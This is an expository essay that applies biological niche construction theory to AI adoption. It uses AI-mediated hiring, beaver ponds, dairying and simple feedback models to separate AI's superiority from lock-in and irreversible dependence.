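# Can AI reshape its environment until that environment requires more AI?

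## Niche construction and the question it raises about AI

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their environment and thereby change the natural selection that acts on them or on others. Biologists developed the idea for animals, plants and microbes, but hiring now shows a somewhat similar pattern. Job applicants use AI to write and send applications, and employers use AI to sort them. Recruiters process about 291 applications for each hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). An employer who went back to reading every application by hand would have almost three times as many to read per hire. The question is whether AI use more generally alters skills, institutions, workloads and infrastructure until going without AI becomes difficult, and whether anyone can then undo the change.

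The hiring figures are only suggestive. Walker's baseline predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and one-click application buttons also increase the number of applications, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. The loop is easier to document than to measure. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) covers the employers' side of the loop, and Cawley (2026), in *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV*, describes applicants rewriting their CVs to get past the software.

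### The beaver and its pond

A niche here means all the selection pressures that a population faces. A selection pressure is any feature of an environment that makes some traits or practices spread at the expense of others. A long winter, for example, is an external selection pressure on fur, because growing more fur does not shorten the winter.

The beaver is the standard example of an animal that makes part of its own niche. It dams a stream and creates a lake, which changes how nutrients cycle, how dead matter decomposes and which plants grow along the bank, according to the University of St Andrews' online guide to niche construction. Beavers then live and breed beside the lake, where selection favours different traits than it would beside a running stream. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, point out that this altered selection affects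 traits well beyond dam building, including social behaviour and vulnerability to disease.

The lake can also outlast its builders. A young beaver inherits a pond from its parents as well as genes. Biologists call the pond an ecological inheritance, meaning a change to an environment that persists and affects those who come later. For *Fate of 150 Year Old Beaver Ponds* (2015), Johnston took 64 dam and pond sites from an 1868 map of the country near Ishpeming, Michigan, and looked for them again in 2014. About 72% were still discernible. Most of the losses were due to mining, house building and the rerouting of streams. Johnston credits the beavers' resilience, and upkeep does seem to matter, since families of beavers maintain their dams for decades. A constructed environment that lasts only as long as somebody keeps repairing it is easier to lose, and easier to get rid of, than one that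 lasts because it is made of durable materials.

Beavers could swim before they built dams, so dams did not give them their swimming bodies. *The oldest semi-aquatic beaver in the world*, a study of fossil beavers, dates semi-aquatic movement to the Oligocene, which ended about 23 million years ago, in an ancestor that living beavers share with several extinct lineages. Dam building evolved later, within the genus of the living beavers. A good fit between a creature and its surroundings is therefore poor evidence that the surroundings shaped the creature. The same goes for tools, so AI may suit a workplace that never adapted to it.

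Earthworms are in some ways a closer match for the question about AI. Their ancestors lived in fresh water, and after millions of years on land earthworms still have much of a freshwater worm's physiology. According to the University of St Andrews, they survive on land because they process the soil in ways that let them draw water into their bodies more easily. Because they change the soil, they have not needed to evolve a typical land animal's body. Presumably this has also left them badly equipped for soil that no worm has processed.

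Darwin wrote about worms and soil, but the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in the early 1980s that organisms help to make the conditions that select them, rather than passively adapting to given ones. Most readers took this as a criticism of adaptationism, the habit of explaining traits as adaptations, and did little to develop it. John Odling-Smee of Oxford coined the term "niche construction" in 1988 and introduced ecological inheritance in the same work. He later built mathematical models of both with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman.

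Biologists still disagree about what niche construction amounts to. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), one advocate and four sceptics agree that it happens but disagree over whether it is an evolutionary process in its own right, alongside natural selection, or just one of the many things that give natural selection something to act on. The question about AI does not depend on who is right. It depends only on the sceptics' modest version, in which organisms change an environment and the changed environment favours different traits.

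### Three criteria

The definition is so broad that almost anything qualifies. A warm-blooded animal heats the air around it, and that counts. To make the idea testable, Blake Matthews and colleagues proposed three criteria in 2014, which Laland and colleagues give in simplified form:

1. An organism changes its environment to a significant degree.

2. The change alters the selection pressures on some recipient, which may be the organism itself or another.

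3. At least one recipient population evolves in response, and the environmental change is the cause.

Changing the environment and altering selection are enough for niche construction. Evolution by niche construction also requires an evolutionary response to that selection, which is the hard part to show. Laland and colleagues concede that for many familiar examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet demonstrated that the building affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. Even a large effect on other species may not involve evolution. *Ecosystem Engineers at Work*, a study of beaver ponds in a Central European mountain forest, found distinct bird communities at the ponds and more diversity at the larger ones, but birds can settle at a new pond without any evolutionary change.

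Dairy farming is a case where there is evidence that a population evolved in response to a change it had made to its environment. In populations with a history of dairy farming, more adults carry the gene variants that let them digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Scott-Phillips and colleagues review work concluding that dairy farming came before the variants spread, the reverse of what biologists had long supposed. The order matters because if the variants had spread first, the same correlation between herding and lactose digestion would not have been evidence that farming caused the spread.

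Several writers have applied niche construction to technology. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats a technology platform as a builder of its own niche, in which apps, accessories and a connected user base keep people in the system. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI coding agents niche constructors because they reshape the codebases in which they later operate. AI use spreads as a practice, so "evolves" has to mean a change in adoption, the fraction of people, firms or tasks that use AI. Replacing evolution with adoption creates its own problems, the first of which is deciding what counts as the organism.

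On that reading, hiring meets some of the criteria better than others. The environment has changed, though AI is only one cause, and there is experimental evidence that selection has changed too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 resumes written by people before generative AI was common, had several language models write their own versions, and then had the models compare the two. With content quality controlled, most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, with a bias of 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes. These were simulations, and applicants seldom know which model an employer uses, but screening with a language model appears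 to penalise applicants who write unaided.

Walker reports that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Nobody has shown that the flood of applications caused employers to adopt these interviews. Employers might have bought the software to save money however many applications they received. Some applicants also resist the change, and 38% say they have walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. The definition of niche construction does not require the changed environment to favour whoever changed it.

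Outside hiring, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) found changes in Etsy listings after ChatGPT's release that are consistent with sellers adjusting their pages to influence AI agents. This is observational evidence of an environment adapting to AI, but it doesn't show whether shoppers who browse without an agent are worse off.

### Two outcomes under the same conditions

A changed environment matters most when it can keep a practice going after the original reason for it has gone. Suppose people in a town can drive or take the bus. When most of them ride, the company runs a bus every ten minutes and riding is convenient. When few ride, the company cuts the service to one bus an hour, and everybody who can drive does. Each arrangement sustains itself with the same streets, wages and petrol price. This is called bistability, where two stable outcomes are possible under the same conditions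 and which one occurs depends on history.

Suppose petrol gets cheaper, starting from $2 a litre, when the buses are full. Some riders leave, but the service holds until the price falls to, say, $1.20. Then the company starts cutting buses, more riders leave because of the cuts, and the town switches to driving. That price is a tipping point, the value of a condition at which one stable outcome disappears and the system moves to the other. Returning the price to $2 does not bring the riders back, because at $2 hardly anyone will give up a car for an hourly bus. It might take $2.80 to fill the buses again. The gap between $1.20 and $2.80 is called hysteresis.

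At $2, after the change, the town is in lock-in. Heavy driving persists under conditions in which it would not have arisen, since people used to take the bus at that same price. Petrol at $2.80 would end the lock-in. A year of frequent, publicly funded buses might also end it, by rebuilding the habit of riding without changing the price of petrol. Either would be an escape condition, a change that lets the system leave the outcome it is stuck in. The lock-in depends on how strongly the timetable responds to the number of riders. If the company ran a bus every ten minutes regardless, it would lose some passengers when petrol became cheap and regain them when it became expensive again.

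### Superiority, lock-in and irreversible dependence

People who say that society is becoming dependent on AI may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is superiority, which means that AI spreads because it is better. In the models, this is a positive intrinsic advantage, the gain from using AI before anything has adapted to it. A stronger claim is lock-in, which means that AI spreads or stays because the environment has adapted to it, so adoption remains high where AI's own merits would not have been enough. The strongest claim is irreversible dependence, which is lock-in that no available change of conditions can undo within a stated time.

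The economic history article *Path dependence* describes how new railway lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another. Superiority is therefore a poor explanation for the prevailing gauge's spread. The choice of gauge is not irreversible either. A railway is reluctant to convert alone, but less so when its neighbours convert too, and the remaining obstacle is the cost of the physical work.

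A tool can be both better than the alternatives and locked in by its environment. Either way, adoption is high and people complain when they lose access. Telling the two apart requires comparing how the same people work with and without AI, both in a setting that has adapted to AI and in one that has not. If AI helps as much in the unadapted setting, it is simply better. If it helps only where the workload, the screening software or the workers' own habits have already changed, the environment accounts for the advantage.

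Removing AI from a setting that has adapted to it cannot by itself show whether AI is simply better than what came before or whether the setting has come to depend on it. *AIDev* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, cites an estimate that developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during a temporary regional restriction on access to language models. One would expect a loss of that size if the tools were useful and nothing else had changed, but also if the developers had lost some skill. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the developers' productivity after losing AI with their productivity before they had it. A fall back to the old level points to AI's superiority, while a fall below it, once the first disruption has passed, means that something has adapted in the meantime.

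METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into a related problem when it timed developers on software tasks randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI (METR, 2026). In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second round that began in August 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. But in that round 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the "disallowed" group. METR attributes this mainly to higher expectations of what AI can do, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. That could mean that AI is faster, that developers who always use it lose the habit of working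 without it, or both. The tools in the trial are now well out of date, but finding developers willing to work without AI has probably become harder as the tools have improved.

Hiring allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the environment and leave the applicant alone. Xu and colleagues did roughly this by telling the screening models to ignore where a resume came from, or by pooling their verdicts with those of smaller models. The preference for AI-written resumes over human ones fell by 17% to 63%, so that much of the advantage came from the screener. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compared cover letters that were all AI-written, so its results concern which AI an applicant uses. The set-up also mattered in this study, where the strongest average preference for one writing model fell from 0.45 to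 0.12 on the paper's scale once the evaluator could read the CV as well as the letter.

Both results count against irreversible dependence in this part of hiring, at least for the bias in the screening. An employer can rewrite a screening prompt in an afternoon, but rebuilding a department of people who read applications would take much longer. Anyone who claims that the dependence is irreversible has to say how much longer, and which remedies they have ruled out.

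## How a changed environment can hold a behaviour in place

In the bus example, the timetable and the number of riders each depend on the other. Biologists have studied loops like this since the 1990s using two rules, one for how a population changes its surroundings and one for how the surroundings change the population. Written as equations, the rules show what a loop needs to hold a behaviour in place, and some loops that look strong lack it.

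### A gene, a resource and a second gene

Kevin Laland, John Odling-Smee and Marcus Feldman published the standard model in 1999. In it, one gene has two versions, and animals with the "builder" version add to a resource in the environment, such as the water behind a dam. The amount of the resource determines which version of a second gene does better. In their earlier model, from *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), the resource depended only on the builders. In the 1999 model, the resource can also renew itself and run down independently of the animals.

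Write R for the amount of the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p for the frequency of the builder version. In generation t,

R(t) = λ₁ · R(t−1) · (1 − γ · p(t)) + λ₂ · p(t) + λ₃

Here λ₁ is the share of the last generation's resource that survives natural loss, λ₂ is the effect of building, and λ₃ is the amount that arrives naturally. The γ term is for traits that use up the resource. The model includes either building or using up, but not both, so γ is zero in the building case that follows.

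In *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) replaced the first gene with a learned practice and got nearly the same results as before, provided that children copy their parents without bias. Their example of yam farming shows why the resource needs its own equation. Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams, and water collects in the clearings, where malarial mosquitoes breed. Malaria then favours the sickle-cell gene variant, because one copy gives some protection. But standing water also depends on rainfall, which the farmers do not control, so a plot of yam growing against sickle-cell frequency would not show a clear relationship.

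If p stays constant, R settles at (λ₂p + λ₃) / (1 − λ₁). One set of values that Laland and colleagues plot is λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.4 and λ₃ = 0.1. With these values, R settles at 0.2 if none of the population builds, 0.5 if 37.5% builds, and 1 if all of it builds.

If nothing else is acting on the second gene, selection favours one version of it, A, when R is above one half and the other version when R is below one half. The builders can therefore cause A to spread through the whole population without taking over themselves, as long as they become common enough to push R above one half.

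### Delays and harmful traits

The resource responds late because part of each generation's supply is left over from the generation before, and a larger λ₁ makes the delay longer. Suppose R still settles at 0.2 without builders and at 1 with only builders, but λ₁ is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If builders suddenly replace everyone else, R takes five generations to pass one half. If they all vanish after R has reached 1, R stays above one half for another nine generations, and selection keeps favouring A even though no builders remain. With λ₁ at 0.5, R crosses one half within a generation or two in both cases.

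Biologists call the late start inertia and the late stop momentum. The online guide *Evolutionary models of niche construction* reports both in the 1999 model and some later ones, along with sudden "catastrophic" responses to selection. How long the effects last depends on how much weight a model gives to past generations. In *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, Fogarty and Wade (2022) multiply each generation's contribution by a constant factor with every generation that passes. If the factor is 0.9, a contribution still has about a third of its original effect after ten generations. They mention other possible rules, including one in which the earliest generations count most.

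The second gene also takes time to respond. Selection works against A until R passes one half, and A may become very rare before then. Laland and colleagues found that when a learned practice spreads slowly, A can fall below one copy in ten million before selection starts to favour it. By then a small population might have lost A, leaving the improved environment nothing to select unless a new mutation restores it.

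In the model, a trait that would otherwise be harmful can also spread. Fitness, roughly the relative number of surviving offspring, has a fixed part and a part that depends on R. Animals carry two copies of the gene. In one set of values that Laland and colleagues plot, the fixed part is 1.1 for two copies of A, 1.0 for one of each and 0.9 for two copies of the rival, so the rival would disappear if fitness had only this part. The resource adds 0.3 × R for two copies of A, 0.3 × √(R(1 − R)) for one of each and 0.3 × (1 − R) for two copies of the rival.

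| Resource R | Two copies of A | One of each | Two copies of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When the resource is absent, individuals with two copies of the rival do best and those with one copy of each version do worst, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. The rival takes over if it makes up more than a third of the gene copies at the start; otherwise A takes over. This is bistability in a textbook genetic model, and the version with the lower fixed fitness can win.

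The same numbers produce a one-way change. A population of the rival can resist A as long as R stays below about 0.24, but once R rises past that value, A takes over. Returning R to zero does not bring the rival back, because its first few carriers would nearly all have one copy of each version, which is the worst combination. No other level of R brings it back either. This result depends on the modelling choice to give mixed pairs poor fitness when the resource is scarce, so it may not hold in every constructed environment.

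### When the change favours the builders

So far, builders change the resource and the resource changes the second gene, but nothing in that chain makes builders more common. Building might spread or die out for unrelated reasons. A practice sustains itself only if the change it makes leads to more of that practice.

Building can spread if builders also tend to carry A, because selection for A then increases building too. Laland and colleagues found that this statistical association fades within a few generations and seldom matters when the whole population shares one resource and mates at random. In *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, Silver and Di Paolo (2006) modelled a population spread out in space, where individuals affected the resource around them. The building trait took over the population under a broad range of conditions. The local resource favoured A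 near the builders, so the two traits stayed associated and selection for A also spread building.

*Runaway cultural niche construction* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2011) extended this idea to learned practices. "Runaway" comes from the theory of extravagant plumage, in which females' preference for long feathers and males' feather length increase together, each favouring the other. In the cultural version, a learned practice replaces the preference and a gene replaces the feathers.

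Dairying is the usual example. A family that keeps cattle has milk, and adults who can digest milk get more food from the herd and raise more children. Their children inherit the gene variant for digesting milk and learn from them how to keep cattle. The variant and the practice end up in the same families, so herding spreads when the variant does. According to *The Anthropocene condition* (Ellis, 2024), both become common and people depend more and more on dairying. Rendell and colleagues found that under some conditions the process also favours genes that make people better at learning from others, which would help the next practice spread.

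For dairying to become a runaway loop, herding must have favoured the variants, and the variants must then have made people rely more on dairying. Farming came first, which supports the first claim, but the second is harder to show. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the two claims as possible readings of the same correlation, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

A loop can also sustain itself by damaging the environment. Ellis, Magliocca and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving the Anthropocene*, give the example of tillage, which gradually makes soil less fertile, so farmers have to manure it or plant several crops together to keep up their yields. Similarly, hunters who deplete their preferred prey have to learn to catch a wider range of species. In both cases, people become more dependent on intensive methods because simpler ones no longer work as well. The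 hiring example is partly like this, if there are so many applications that reading them by hand becomes impractical.

Ellis and colleagues want to explain why human societies grew as farming became more intensive, and they concede that archaeology cannot settle which caused which. They propose simulations in which researchers can change one without the other. Ellis also denies that runaway niche construction is inevitable or always leads in the same direction.

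This can happen without genes. In *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012) modelled two learned traits, one of which changes how the other affects fitness. In one of their cases, the second trait lowers a person's fitness by 20% if they also have the first trait and by 60% if they don't. Parents pass on the second trait readily and the first one poorly. The population ends up with both traits or with neither, depending on how common each was at the start. Both outcomes are stable, although people with neither trait have higher fitness.

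Laland and colleagues had already found that copying can override selection. In one of their examples, people with a practice have a fitness of 1.1, against 0.9 for everyone else, but the practice disappears because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples adopt it. So the spread of a practice is weak evidence that it benefits the people who adopt it. Creanza and colleagues found that, with selection and a preference for similar mates, most combinations of parameter values lead to a single outcome, so bistability is not the usual result in these cultural models either.

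### Free riders

Those who produce a resource that everybody can use may do better by leaving the work to others. Suppose ten beavers live on one lake. Building a dam takes 3 units of effort and gives every beaver on the lake 1 unit of benefit. If all ten build, each gets 10 units of benefit for 3 units of effort, a net gain of 7. But a beaver that stops building loses only the 1 unit of benefit from its own dam and saves 3 units of effort. Every beaver therefore does better by stopping, whatever the others do, but if they all stop, there is no lake.

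David Krakauer, Karen Page and Douglas Erwin analysed this dilemma in *Diversity, dilemmas, and monopolies of niche construction* (2009) and found that a shared constructed resource attracts free riders. This is less of a problem if the builder can keep most of the benefit. That fits Silver and Di Paolo's finding, since a resource that stays near its builders goes mainly to them and their offspring.

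The result means that an environment can adapt to AI without locking AI in. Suppose a company tidies its records so that AI can search them, and employees find them easier to search without AI too. If both ways of working gain equally, the choice between them is unchanged. The adaptation holds AI use in place only if it helps users more than non-users, or hurts non-users more. An employee who avoids AI but benefits from the tidier records is a free rider in Krakauer's sense, and a company where many people did this might stop paying for the tidying.

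### Games with environmental feedback

Free riding can produce cycles as well as collapse. In 2016 Joshua Weitz and colleagues studied a game in which one strategy, cooperation, restores the environment and the other, defection, degrades it. Let x here be the fraction of cooperators and n the quality of the environment, from 0 to 1. As Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, restate it, the environment changes at a rate proportional to

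n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

where θ is how fast cooperators restore the environment compared with how fast defectors degrade it. If θ is 2, the environment holds steady when a third of the population cooperates, and it improves when more do.

A poor environment can favour cooperation. Cooperators then increase and the environment recovers, but the recovery gives defectors the advantage again, and the environment declines. Weitz and colleagues called this an oscillatory tragedy of the commons. *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control* lists overgrazing, overfishing and antibiotic overuse among the problems where this kind of feedback may apply. The original model makes the strong assumption that everybody has the same environment, but *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) found the oscillations in a model where resources differ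 from place to place.

In Weitz's model the environment changes only when somebody acts on it. Tilman and colleagues also let it change by itself. In one of their cases, every player emits a pollutant, at a high or low rate depending on strategy, and the pollutant breaks down over time. If nobody changes strategy, the pollution settles at a level that depends on how many players use each strategy. After rescaling, the state of the environment, n, moves towards x at a speed proportional to the gap between them. An environment of this kind follows behaviour with a delay, and the past affects it only through that delay.

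They then show that the long-run outcome depends on four incentives, which they explain using a fishery. The first is the incentive to "lead a gold rush", which means being the first to fish heavily when fish are plentiful and everybody else fishes lightly. The second is the incentive to be the first to cut back when the stock is poor and everybody else fishes heavily. The other two are the incentives to make each of these switches after everybody else has.

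If no fisher gains by being the first to switch between light and heavy fishing, in either direction, the population has two stable states: everyone fishes lightly and fish are plentiful, or everyone fishes heavily and fish are scarce. It stays in whichever state it reaches, even if the heavy fishers would all prefer the other. If fishers gain by switching first in both directions, neither state is stable, and the fishery either settles in between or cycles. Lasting cycles also require the environment to change slowly compared with behaviour. If it changes quickly, the fishers adjust before they overshoot.

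### A worked illustration

Two equations are enough to apply this reasoning to AI. They are an illustration, and the numbers used are not estimates. From here on, x is adoption and e is the degree to which the environment has adapted to AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A prime marks a rate of change per year.

x' = x(1 − x)(a + g · e)

e' = (x − e) / T

Here a is AI's intrinsic advantage, and the feedback strength g is how much a fully adapted environment adds to it. The advantage of using AI in the current environment is therefore a + g · e. Adoption rises when this sum is positive and falls when it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) makes adoption change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody uses AI, as one would expect if people copy each other.

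The second equation has the same form as the rule for the pollutant. The environment moves towards the current level of adoption with an adjustment time of T years. In the 1999 recursion, a resource changes in much the same way, and its adjustment time is 1 / (1 − λ₁) generations, or ten generations when λ₁ is 0.9.

If a = −0.2 and g = 0.5, AI users are worse off by 0.2 in an environment that has not adapted, so a few early users give up and adoption returns to zero. In a fully adapted environment they are better off by 0.3, so a few people who quit soon come back, and full adoption is stable too. In Tilman's terms, there is no advantage in being the first user or the first to quit. The value of a + g · e is zero at e = 0.4. If adoption and adaptation are both above 0.4, they rise to 1, and if both are below it, they fall to zero. Frigerio and colleagues' model of reliance on AI has the same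 form at equilibrium.

Suppose AI improves while hardly anybody uses it. Raising a from −0.2 to −0.05 has no lasting effect, because the first users still lose by adopting it. Adoption stays low until a rises above 0. At a = 0.05, for example, adoption climbs to 1 and the environment adapts. If the price of AI then goes up and a returns to −0.2, nobody stops using it, because a + g is still 0.3. Full adoption ends only when a falls below −0.5.

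This is hysteresis, and the gap between the two tipping points equals g. High adoption is locked in anywhere in the gap, but the strength of the lock-in varies. The adoption threshold is −a/g, so at a = −0.45 it is 0.9. Full adoption is still stable there, but if a little over a tenth of users left and stayed away until the environment adjusted, the rest would leave too.

Similarly, Han and Hui (2014) remark in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* that a species can persist in areas that it could not invade. They built a spatial version of the 1999 model on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, with the natural renewal of the resource increasing smoothly from bottom to top. Different genotypes settled into bands with sharp edges, and stronger niche construction moved the bands towards poorer areas. But some banding appeared even without niche construction, so an abrupt boundary between places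 where people use AI and places where they don't would be poor evidence of feedback, since it might only reflect a threshold in local costs.

The adjustment time T affects which stable outcome a population reaches, but not which outcomes are stable. In the earlier example, where a = −0.2, a fashion for AI might raise adoption to 60% at once, before the environment has adapted. If T is one year, adoption slips to about 58% while the environment adapts, then climbs to 100%. If T is ten years, the environment adapts too slowly, and adoption drops below 40% after about six years and eventually falls to zero. T also determines how long a suspension of AI use would have to last before people no longer wanted to resume it.

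The equations assume that an environment reverts as quickly as it adapts, which is doubtful for something like a disbanded department. Using a separate, longer adjustment time for reversion would slow the return without moving either tipping point. The equations also let e fall to zero once use stops, so they include lock-in but not permanent damage, such as the loss of a gene version.

When a is positive, AI spreads without any lock-in. At a = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the first users gain, adoption climbs to 1 from any starting point above zero, and full adoption is the only stable outcome. The feedback speeds up the spread, but people would adopt AI even if g were zero. If a later turned negative, people would drop AI if g were zero, but at g = 0.5 they would keep it until a fell below −0.5. While a is still positive, both populations reach full adoption, so an observer could not tell them apart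 from the level of adoption alone. Comparing users with non-users in a fully adapted workplace would measure only the sum a + g.

Positive feedback can also be too weak to hold a behaviour in place. With a = −0.2 and g = 0.1, AI users are still worse off by 0.1 in a fully adapted environment, and adoption falls to zero from any starting point below 1. Lock-in requires a negative a and a g large enough to outweigh it.

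When g is negative, there is no lock-in. g would be negative if, for example, employers received so many polished cover letters that they stopped giving them any weight, so that each additional user made AI less worth using. With a = 0.2 and g = −0.5, adoption settles at 40% whether it starts at 5% or 95%. If T is longer than about two years, adoption swings above and below 40% before settling there. Raising a to 0.3 moves adoption to 60%, and lowering it back to 0.2 returns adoption to 40%.

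## What counts as the organism when AI does the constructing

In the two equations for adoption, the organism is the use of AI, a practice that people take up or drop. The organism could instead be the AI models, which developers and users keep or discard, or the firms that use them. The choice matters because each can spread without the others. For example, one chatbot can displace another without changing the share of people who use AI.

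### Models, practices and firms

AI models vary in ability, price and manner, and developers and users decide which ones last, but inheritance is harder to apply to them. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes current language models as persisting without descent. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models have no offspring. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives.

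A practice can vary in whether people do a task with or without AI. People see how others fare and tend to copy those who do well. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) both model this process by having each simulated person occasionally compare results with a randomly chosen peer, who may work differently. With the values Lambiotte uses, a person has a 50% chance of copying a peer who earns the same amount, and a 62% chance if the peer earns 0.3 more, on a scale where an expert working alone earns 1.

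People can copy a colleague's habit of working with or without AI, but not the colleague's skill. Someone who has relied on AI for a long time can start working without it, as a skilled colleague does, but will then do only as well as their own faded skill allows. In biological terms, only the habit is heritable, which makes using AI easier to copy than working without it.

Most of the earlier adoption models that Frigerio and colleagues review also follow this practice, whether they describe one worker deciding how much to delegate or a habit spreading through social contact. One drawback is that somebody who checks spelling with AI and somebody who hands over the whole document both count as users. Another is that Frigerio and colleagues hold the AI's performance fixed while people's skills change.

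Firms vary in how they organise work, and competition determines which of them grow, but as Rainey points out, they do not ordinarily reproduce. AI might change that. If a firm encoded its routines, accumulated knowledge and training procedures in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, recruit new people and create a business that resembled its parent. Rainey predicts that such firms would select, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. Franchise chains already use manuals to copy businesses in a similar way, so AI may mainly change how much of a firm its owners can copy.

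| What spreads | What varies | What selects | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Ability, price, manner | Choices by developers and users | Improvements kept through retraining |
| The practice of using AI | Doing a task with or without AI | Results that people see and copy | The habit, without the skill |
| Firms that use AI | How much of the work runs through AI | Competition between firms | Little so far; routines, if AI makes them portable |

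The practice of using AI is the most useful of the three choices of organism for asking whether going without AI puts people at a disadvantage. The environment is then whatever AI use changes, such as workloads, screening software and people's skills, and the selection pressure is the resulting advantage or disadvantage of using AI. The ecological inheritance is the workloads and procedures that earlier users leave to newcomers to a job. The evolutionary response is a change in AI adoption.

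Firms still matter, because adoption can rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each, and only one uses AI. If that firm grows to 300 employees, adoption rises from 50% to 75%. Persuading individual workers would do little to reverse such a rise.

### Selection and development

Skill fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is part of the worker as well as part of what AI use changes. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, draws a distinction that can help. A selective niche is the set of conditions that determine which variants survive and reproduce, while a developmental niche is the set that shape how an individual grows up. Organisms construct both, and the same surroundings can belong to both.

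Stotz's example is the waterflea, a tiny crustacean that grows a protective spiked helmet when the larvae of a certain fly are hunting nearby. The waterflea responds to chemicals that the larvae release, so those chemicals are part of its developmental niche. The larvae kill waterfleas, so they are part of its selective niche. Waterfleas whose parents met the predator may grow helmets even where there are no predators, in which case their development has prepared them for conditions they never meet.

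Loss of skill is mainly a developmental effect. A trainee who drafts everything with AI may become a different kind of worker from one who drafts by hand, even if the two never compete. By contrast, screening software that favors AI-written resumes changes which applicants get interviews without changing their abilities.

Developmental effects can lead to selection. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, practice raises a person's skill and reliance on AI lowers it, which is a developmental effect. That skill then determines how much the person earns without AI, and so how likely others are to copy them, which is selection. Stotz accepts that developmental niche construction affects selection indirectly in this way, but complains that advocates of niche construction often fail to distinguish the two.

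The difference affects what it would take to undo a change. An employer can alter the selection on every applicant at once by rewriting a screening prompt, but taking AI out of a training programme helps people only as fast as they practise, and does nothing for those who have already left. Stotz also cites the biologist Alex Badyaev's view that selection arises from a mismatch between the environment an organism develops in and the one it has to function in. By that reasoning, people who learned their trade with AI are at a disadvantage only where they have to work without it, such as in an exam or during an outage. If AI were always available, their lack of unaided skill might never show.

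These changes also happen on different timescales. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes niche construction over evolutionary time, several generations of a society, one person's life and a single task. Changes on longer timescales always constrain those on shorter ones, but a change on a short timescale may not affect the longer ones. A change in how employers screen affects every applicant, while one applicant who stops using AI has no noticeable effect on the job market. The paper also counts moving to a different environment as niche construction, so a worker who walks away from a job because of an AI interview has changed their own niche but not the employer's hiring system.

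### Does the theory add anything?

In the exchange that Scott-Phillips and colleagues published in 2014, the four sceptics give reasons to doubt that the label "niche construction" explains much. They count natural selection, mutation, migration and random drift as the four processes that change gene frequencies, and they argue that adding niche construction to the list confuses a process with one of its causes. Niche construction can cause selection, but so can a change in the climate, which nobody lists as a fifth process. In their account of dairying, farming changed the conditions, and ordinary natural selection then changed the gene frequencies.

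Sceptics also accuse advocates of niche construction theory of inconsistency, because they define niche construction so broadly that it covers almost anything, yet say that biologists have neglected it. Biologists have studied such effects for decades in work on social behaviour, sexual selection and species that evolve in response to each other. The sceptics also see no prediction from niche construction theory that standard evolutionary theory could not have made.

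Kevin Laland, the advocate in the exchange, concedes the last point but thinks it proves little. The same is true of kin selection, the theory that animals help relatives because they share genes, and biologists find it very useful. Laland asks whether anyone using the standard approach actually made the predictions. For a long time, those who used it had the order of events in the dairying case wrong. The sceptics answer that standard theory explains the correct order just as well.

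Laland's reply to the comparison with climate is more important for AI. Unlike a winter, an environment that organisms change, such as a beaver's lake, depends on how many of them are changing it, often over many generations. This dependence produces the delays and momentum in the 1999 model, and the equations for AI include it as the term linking the environment to adoption. The analysis of AI requires only that such feedback exists, which the sceptics accept.

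An economist could raise the same complaint about applying biology to AI, since economics already has theories of lock-in. Lambiotte describes the loss of skill as a switching cost, a standard idea in economics. People incur this cost when they leave AI, and it grows the longer they have used AI. The mathematics would be the same if we spoke only of switching costs. The biological approach is useful mostly because its three criteria require separate evidence that the environment changed, that selection changed and that adoption responded.

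### Selection without reproduction

A more specific objection is that natural selection needs reproduction, and AI does not reproduce. This matters little if the organism is the practice of using AI, since that practice spreads by copying. It is a bigger problem for anyone who treats AI models or firms as the organism.

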